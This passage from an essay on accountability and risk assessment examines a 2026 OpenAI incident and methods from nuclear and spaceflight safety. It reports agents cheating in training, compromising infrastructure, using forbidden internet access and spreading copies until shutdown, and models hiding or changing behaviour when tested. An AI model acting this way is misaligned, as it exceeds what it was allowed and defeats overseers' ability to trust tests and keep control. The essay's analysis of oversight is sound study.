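People also shaped this behaviour. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise the infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on settings that staff had chosen, although OpenAI designed the test after it knew what to look for. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, expects models to pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train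 them otherwise, and argues that competition gives companies little reason to add safety controls voluntarily.

### Who should answer for it

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to all talk of rogue agents. They argue that such language presents managers' decisions as the conduct of a machine, and so helps the company's defence. People at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules for certain work and resumed the tests. Nguyen and colleagues describe 64 days of conventional failures, from the sighting on 26 May until staff shut down the last copy on 29 July.

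Systemic explanations face a similar charge. If launch pressure, a poor test environment and missing reports all contributed, each manager can blame the system and avoid being held responsible. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, instead concludes from the emails that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it does nothing.

Defenders of the systemic view can reply that a proper analysis makes responsibility more specific. To draw a control structure, an investigator must establish who could stop a test, who set the launch date and who received which warning. This usually shifts attention to people higher in the organisation. The on-call staff of 27 June are the easiest people to blame, because their advice is on record and turned out to be wrong. But under Reason's substitution test, they would not be to blame if their colleagues would have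 given the same advice. The people who decided how much on-call staff knew, and whether they could stop a test without permission, bear more responsibility.

The reply is weaker when extended to executives. The substitution test suits people who cannot change the conditions they work under, whereas an executive can delay a launch or pay for monitoring. The test should therefore not excuse executives on the grounds that any rival would also have put the release date first, even if competition explains their choice. It is reasonable to hold people responsible when they have both knowledge and authority, and if the *Times* report is accurate, some of OpenAI's executives had both.

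People who assign blame also have to avoid hindsight. Nguyen and colleagues head their entry for 27 June "Monitoring alert overridden", while OpenAI describes an investigation that ended in the wrong advice. The same entry mentions roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, but these totals come from outside investigators who examined a period ending on 13 July, so the on-call staff could not have seen activity on that scale. Nguyen and colleagues have a stronger case about the restart, because by then OpenAI had found clear evidence of a serious compromise.

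Punishment can also discourage companies from disclosing what they know. Much of the case against OpenAI depends on facts it chose to publish, including the sighting in May, and another developer might conclude that silence is safer. A just culture tries to solve this problem inside a company. Outside it, the better solution is to make disclosure compulsory, so that an honest company does not expose itself more than a secretive one. Governments can also separate compensation from individual blame, since a company can owe money for damage it causes even if none of its employees was reckless. Replacing managers would reduce future risk only if their successors had different incentives or saw the replacements as a warning.

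### What investigators still need to establish

OpenAI did invite outsiders to investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied what the agents did and why, but not how well the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation worked. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May and the eventual detection. The three had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. Because there was so much material, they relied for much of the analysis on another OpenAI model that was itself involved in the incident.

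Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during their final visit, when they received much more complete data. A shorter investigation would have reached a different conclusion, and a longer one might have too.

No comparable outside work examines the managers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's review. The technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded to earlier signals. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries and could obtain internal messages that OpenAI has not volunteered. However, investigators who look only for broken laws may not ask why sensible people thought the tests were safe.

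An independent investigation would need the complete record from before May until after 29 July, interviews with staff whom the company had not selected, and protection for those who speak. It should also collect alerts that led to nothing, and find out whether staff ever stopped a test because of one. The answers to a few questions would help to decide between the explanations:

| Question | Answer that would point to missing feedback | Answer that would point to normalised warnings | Answer that would point to a management choice |
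|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the May team's observation? | It never left the team | Others heard of it and regarded such behaviour as routine | A manager understood the danger and put the schedule first |
| Why did the test continue on 27 June? | On-call staff did not know about the forbidden internet access | They had let many similar tests continue | They knew that managers would not accept a delay |
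| Who approved the restart on 7 July, and on what evidence? | Someone who had seen only the report on the outage | Someone who had the earlier reports and thought them unimportant | Someone who knew that the cause was still unclear but had a launch date to meet |
| What did the two employees ask for? | Monitoring that executives wrongly believed was already in place | Monitoring that executives thought unnecessary because earlier tests had ended safely | Monitoring that executives knew was missing and rejected to save time |

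The answers may differ from row to row. For example, the May observation could have stayed within one team while executives knowingly rejected the monitoring that would have revealed the same behaviour. In that case, OpenAI would need a better way to pass on warnings, and its executives would still have to answer for their decision.

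## From organisational conditions to an estimate of risk

Even if investigators established why OpenAI restarted its tests, a board or a regulator would still have to judge how much the organisational conditions behind that decision raise the risk of the next accident. Engineers have tried to quantify such conditions since at least 1990, mostly for reactors and spacecraft. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace how each could develop, estimate the probability of every step and rank the resulting scenarios. A standard assessment includes broken pumps and operators' slips, but not the management decisions that make these failures more or less likely.

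### Multipliers, management models and networks

The simplest remedy is to split a component's failure rate into two parts. In a method that Ghosh and Apostolakis (2005), in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, describe, one part is inherent to the component and the other comes from organisational problems such as poor training. If ω (omega) is the ratio of the organisational part to the inherent part, the total failure rate λ is:

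λ = λ(inherent) + λ(organisational) = λ(inherent) × (1 + ω)

The method's developers studied ten years of reports on the containment spray pumps of several nuclear plants and attributed 75% of the events to organisational factors. This implies an ω of 3 (75/25), so the pumps failed four times as often as they would have from inherent causes alone. The 75% depends on how the analysts classified the events, and analysts who look for a weak procedure behind a failure can usually find one.

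A multiplier for each component also misses conditions that affect several components at once. In 1999 one nuclear unit ran at full power with all four of its emergency diesel generators out of action, because the same switch was in the wrong position on each. Another method therefore raises the probability of simultaneous failures that share a cause, such as a maintenance procedure. In a case study with preliminary figures, this doubled the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. That is far less than the hundredfold increase in the invented case of three barriers in a rushed organisation, but the weights came from expert opinion, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. Analysts may also count some effects twice, because failure rates from real plants already reflect how well people ran those plants.

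Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, developed a method that links management decisions to the chance that a system fails. In *The SAM Framework*, Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) named it after its three levels: system, actions and management. Analysts start with the physical system, find the human actions that change its chance of failure, then ask which management decisions make those actions more likely. A Stanford team used the method to link limits on anaesthetists' working hours to their fatigue, and their fatigue to the risk for patients.

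The team took its data from an Australian collection of anonymous reports, described in Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*. Of the first 1,000 reports, 80 concerned a disconnected breathing circuit. Assuming that doctors reported 10% of such events, the team estimated that one happened in about 7 of every 10,000 operations. If the team had assumed 5%, its estimate would have doubled.

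Paté-Cornell's best-known result concerns the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, she and Fischbeck divided the shuttle's surface into zones and estimated, for each zone, the probability that a tile would come off, that its neighbours would follow, that heat would burn through the skin beneath, and that this would destroy a critical system. They put the risk from tile failure at roughly one lost shuttle per 1,000 flights and found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of it. A tile in this critical group therefore carried about 32 times as much risk as one outside it. NASA inspected 10% of the tiles in detail before each flight. Choosing those tiles at random would have covered about 10% of the risk, while choosing them from the critical group would have covered at least 57%.

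The study also traced weak tiles to management. Tile technicians earned less than machinists, so experienced ones left for other jobs. Technicians were also under pressure to finish quickly, and at least one spat into the glue to make it set faster, which could have weakened the bond. NASA later raised the technicians' pay and used the map of critical tiles to plan inspections. But it did not develop an effective way to test the bonds without damaging them, or give astronauts a way to repair the heat shield in orbit.

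A NASA contractor later recalculated the risk from the number of tiles lost in flight instead of the number that were poorly bonded. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to one in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it rose back to about one in 1,000. Poorly bonded tiles were the better measure because technicians could find them before they came off.

In 2003 insulation debris from the fuel tank struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Paté-Cornell had warned NASA about this danger in 1990, but her analysis left out an important part of the system, the reinforced carbon edge of the wing, which the debris seems to have hit first.

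Other researchers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. *Incorporating organizational factors into probabilistic safety assessment of nuclear power plants* (Galán, Mosleh and Izquierdo, 2007) combines such a network with the ω method, and *A Bayesian Belief Network modelling of organisational factors in risk analysis* (Trucco, Cagno and colleagues, 2008) builds one for shipping. The main advantage is that new evidence about one variable, such as an ignored warning, updates the estimates for the others.

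None of these methods has become standard. In 2005, Ghosh and Apostolakis found no consensus on how to include organisational factors, or even on whether it could be done successfully. Pence still called these factors "elusive" in *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2020).

### What one ignored warning is worth

A very small network shows how the reasoning works. Suppose an AI developer has a 30% chance of being in a weak organisational state, in which warnings rarely reach the people who decide, and a 70% chance of being in a strong one. The chance of a serious accident is 5% a year in the weak state and 0.5% in the strong state. All these figures are invented. The estimate for the coming year is the average of the two accident rates, weighted by how likely each state is:

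0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.85%

A newspaper then reports that the company's managers ignored a warning. Suppose such a story would appear about 60% of weak developers and 20% of strong ones. Among 100 developers like this one, 18 of the 30 weak ones and 14 of the 70 strong ones would have such a story. A developer with such a story therefore has an 18 in 32, or 56%, chance of being weak, and the estimated risk rises to 3.0%.

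But perhaps journalists watch these companies so closely that such stories would surface at half of the strong developers too. There would then be 35 stories about strong developers. The chance that a developer with such a story is weak would be 18 out of 53, or 34%, and the estimate would rise only to 2.0%.

| What the observer knows | Chance that the developer is weak | Estimated risk of a serious accident in the next year |
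|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 1.85% |
| A story surfaced; 20% of strong developers have one | 56% | 3.0% |
| A story surfaced; 50% of strong developers have one | 34% | 2.0% |
| No story surfaced; 20% of strong developers have one | 18% | 1.3% |

The same story can raise the estimate by more than 60% or by about 10%, depending on how often strong companies ignore a warning and get caught.

A second story would raise the chance of weakness from 56% to 79% if it were independent of the first. If both journalists spoke to the same two employees, the second story would add almost nothing. Paté-Cornell recommends this kind of reasoning for interpreting warnings because it accounts for false alarms, missed signals and dependence between sources.

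The accident rates affect the estimate even more than the story does. If weak developers had accidents at 10% a year instead of 5%, the estimate would be 3.35% before any story appeared. Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, and we cannot infer them from studies that link safety climate to workplace injuries.

### Leveson's objections and the case for ranking

Leveson argues against relying on such probabilities. They leave out accidents in which no part fails, like the one at the English chemical reactor. A low number can also lead people to dismiss a danger, as with the aircraft battery, and the total can look precise even though it omits flawed requirements and bad management decisions.

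The space shuttle seems to support this criticism. Some early studies put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights, but NASA lost two in the first 113. If those studies had been right, the chance of two losses would have been less than one in a million. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, doubts that independent experts had rigorously reviewed those studies. He points to an early probabilistic assessment that put the risk between one in 230 and one in 76. The actual loss rate, about one in 57, was slightly worse than this range, but if the true risk had been one in 76, the chance of two or more losses would still have been 44%. Numerical estimates can therefore be roughly right, but a reader who saw both sets before the accidents would have needed some way to tell which to trust.

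Apostolakis's main reply is that probabilistic assessment is meant to rank dangers, not to produce a single number. A traditional review of the shuttle's auxiliary power units had identified 313 ways they could fail and put 106 of these on a critical list. A probabilistic assessment then showed that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or the vehicle. Two of the 20 were not on the critical list. With limited money and time, engineers could do more by concentrating on these 20. He adds that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that managers should use the results alongside traditional safety rules.

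This is a strong defence of ranking technical failures, but Apostolakis does not extend it to organisations. He concedes that such assessments leave out how safety culture affects a crew's behaviour, and may always do so. Investigators can easily blame a bad culture after an accident, he writes, but predictive indicators are still hard to find.

Rough figures for organisations can still help with some choices. Suppose the board of the invented developer has read the first story, so the estimated risk is 3.0%, and can afford only one of two measures. Reorganising the safety team would bring the chance of weakness back down to 30% and the risk to 1.85%. A technical safeguard would halve the accident rate in both states and so reduce the risk to 1.5%. The safeguard is the better choice whatever the two accident rates are, as long as weak developers have the higher one, because the reorganisation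 could then cut the risk by at most 47%. But this ranking depends on how well each measure works, and a weak organisation might switch off a safeguard that slowed a launch.

Leveson herself uses models of organisations. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's safety culture in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* to study the factors behind the Columbia accident and the risks of a new independent technical authority. System dynamics represents conditions that influence each other over time, so it suits drift better than a fixed multiplier does. It still requires assumptions about how strongly each condition affects the others.

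Nuclear regulators mostly deal with organisational conditions outside the probability calculation. In 2002 an inspection at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio revealed that leaking acid had eaten away about 70 pounds (32 kg) of steel from the reactor vessel's lid. In places only a thin steel lining still held back the pressure. The plant's own investigators blamed too little focus on safety, among other causes, and noted that bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety. The NRC refused to let the reactor restart until the company had shown that its programmes for correcting problems and learning from experience were adequate. It did not try to turn the investigators' findings into a failure rate. This approach avoids a doubtful number, but inspectors must still decide what counts as adequate.

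Some AI safety researchers want more numerical estimates of risk. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examined five AI companies' safety frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none provided for estimating probabilities. They argue that a company should put a number on its uncertainty even if the number is a guess, because others can then criticise it. This answers part of Leveson's objection, since a published and explained guess is harder to mistake for a measurement. They also predict that honest figures would show that continued scaling is reckless, but they give no estimate of their own to support this.

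### The developer's place in AI risk methods

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this argument must justify a claim about outcomes. A list of good practices that the company followed is not enough, so facts about the organisation matter only if they help to show that the outcome is safe.

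The organisational conditions a safeguard depends on can be easy to overlook. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case describes a safeguard in which an AI assistant monitors how people use the model and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. This works only if that person has time to read the alert, recognises the danger and has the authority to act. OpenAI's alert of June 2026 reached its staff, but they let the test continue.

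A developer could test such a claim by sending its staff realistic false alarms. Even if they handled 100 out of 100 correctly, this would only be good evidence that they miss fewer than about 3%. The illustrative case sets a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. With a 3% miss rate, the other safeguards would have to ensure that such an event reached the monitor less than once in 300,000 years. Staff may also recognise a drill, or handle obvious alarms better than ambiguous ones.

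A safety case covers one system, but a company's staff may be responsible for many. If the cases for five models all rely on the same on-call team, each may look sound on its own even if the team could not handle two emergencies at once. Reviewers should therefore add up the demands on shared staff across all the cases.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics, including Leveson, warn that safety cases can create false assurance. This risk is particularly high for organisational claims, because a written procedure is much easier to produce than evidence that people follow it under pressure.

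Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead. Assessors work through four main categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. For each, they describe how harm could develop and estimate the probability of each step. The developer's organisation is not a main category, so assessors are not prompted at the top level to ask, for example, whether the safety team is short of staff. The organisation can still affect the estimated probability of a step, and Wisakanto and colleagues mention the failure rates of human oversight as possible evidence.

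Their reason is partly that existing standards concentrate on organisational processes and tend to accept the company's own priorities. They want to know how inherently risky a system is. This is a reasonable correction, but the same model can be much more dangerous at a company that ignores alerts. An assessor could therefore estimate the risk from each pathway twice, once for a strong organisation and once for a weak one.

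Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands at least a factor of ten wide to avoid false precision. The invented developer's estimates of 1.85%, 2.0% and 3.0% would all fall in the same band, so a story about an ignored warning would not change its rating. Wide bands are sensible given how uncertain the figures are, but a gradual decline could leave the rating unchanged. The method also requires written reasons for each estimate, which would be more useful for noticing such a decline.

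*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews unresolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. In February 2026 it found no stable scientific consensus. Most AI-specific standards dated from before general-purpose models, and some of the new safety practices conflicted with established risk management. The review includes features of the organisation in what a company should consider when setting the scope of an assessment. But to stay manageable, it leaves out communication, record-keeping, and monitoring and review, which some frameworks call risk governance. These activities failed at Babcock & Wilcox, and OpenAI is now trying to improve them.

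### What carries over from reactors and aircraft

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over how closely rules for AI should follow those of other dangerous industries. Some think company-wide controls from these industries need only minor changes, while others prefer to choose a different tool for each type of harm. Rismani and colleagues tested this more directly and found that STPA and a standard method for analysing component failures revealed hazards in machine-learning systems, but that developers also had to keep monitoring those systems after release.

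Explanations of how organisations fail carry over to AI better than failure rates do. Reviewers with too many alerts will miss some, whether they work in a control room or at an AI company, and an employee who fears losing a bonus will hesitate to delay a reactor restart or an AI launch. Analysts traced 75% of pump failures to organisational factors, but that figure is not evidence of what share of AI incidents has such causes. Reactors and aircraft also differ from AI in four ways that affect how far an assessor can rely on the comparison.

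The small number of past accidents weakens the inference but is not in itself a reason for alarm or comfort. Suppose an observer starts from the original 30% chance that the invented developer is weak, and the developer then goes ten years without a serious accident. Ten such years would occur 60% of the time if the developer were weak throughout and 95% if it were strong. The chance that it is weak would fall only to 21%. Near misses could provide evidence sooner, but only if they predict serious accidents.

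Fast-changing technology makes even this evidence less useful, because ten years of experience would mostly concern models that the company no longer uses. Ghosh and Apostolakis see a similar problem in organisations, which change constantly and often become less vigilant as memories of the last incident fade. Reactor hardware usually changes slowly enough for inspections to keep up, but at an AI developer the technology and the organisation change together. These changes also strengthen the concern, because staff may continue to rely on a safeguard that a new model can get around.

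The lack of a settled standard for AI development mainly makes it harder to compare companies. Aviation software has to meet a standard that requires documentation throughout the software's life, so an auditor can count the missing records. Counting an AI developer's tests is less informative, since a company that runs eight tests may be more careful than one that runs twenty, if the eight are better. The lack of a standard is also some reason for greater concern, because a regulator cannot easily order a company to restore a precaution that nobody has agreed is necessary. But it does not show that any particular company is careless.

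The most serious difference is that an AI system may behave differently when someone assesses it. Collman and colleagues note that in mature industries the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. They add that researchers who found worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs that the model tried to hide it. People also behave better when inspectors are watching, but equipment such as a pump does not change its behaviour because it is being tested.

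If models can recognise a test, a passing result becomes much weaker evidence, while a failing result loses little of its strength. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A pass reduces the chance of danger to about 2%. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and a pass reduces the chance only to 12%. A failed test would still prove that the model was dangerous. The developer then depends more on its staff to notice problems after the tests and to stop work when they do, so a weakness in the organisation matters more than it would if the tests were reliable.
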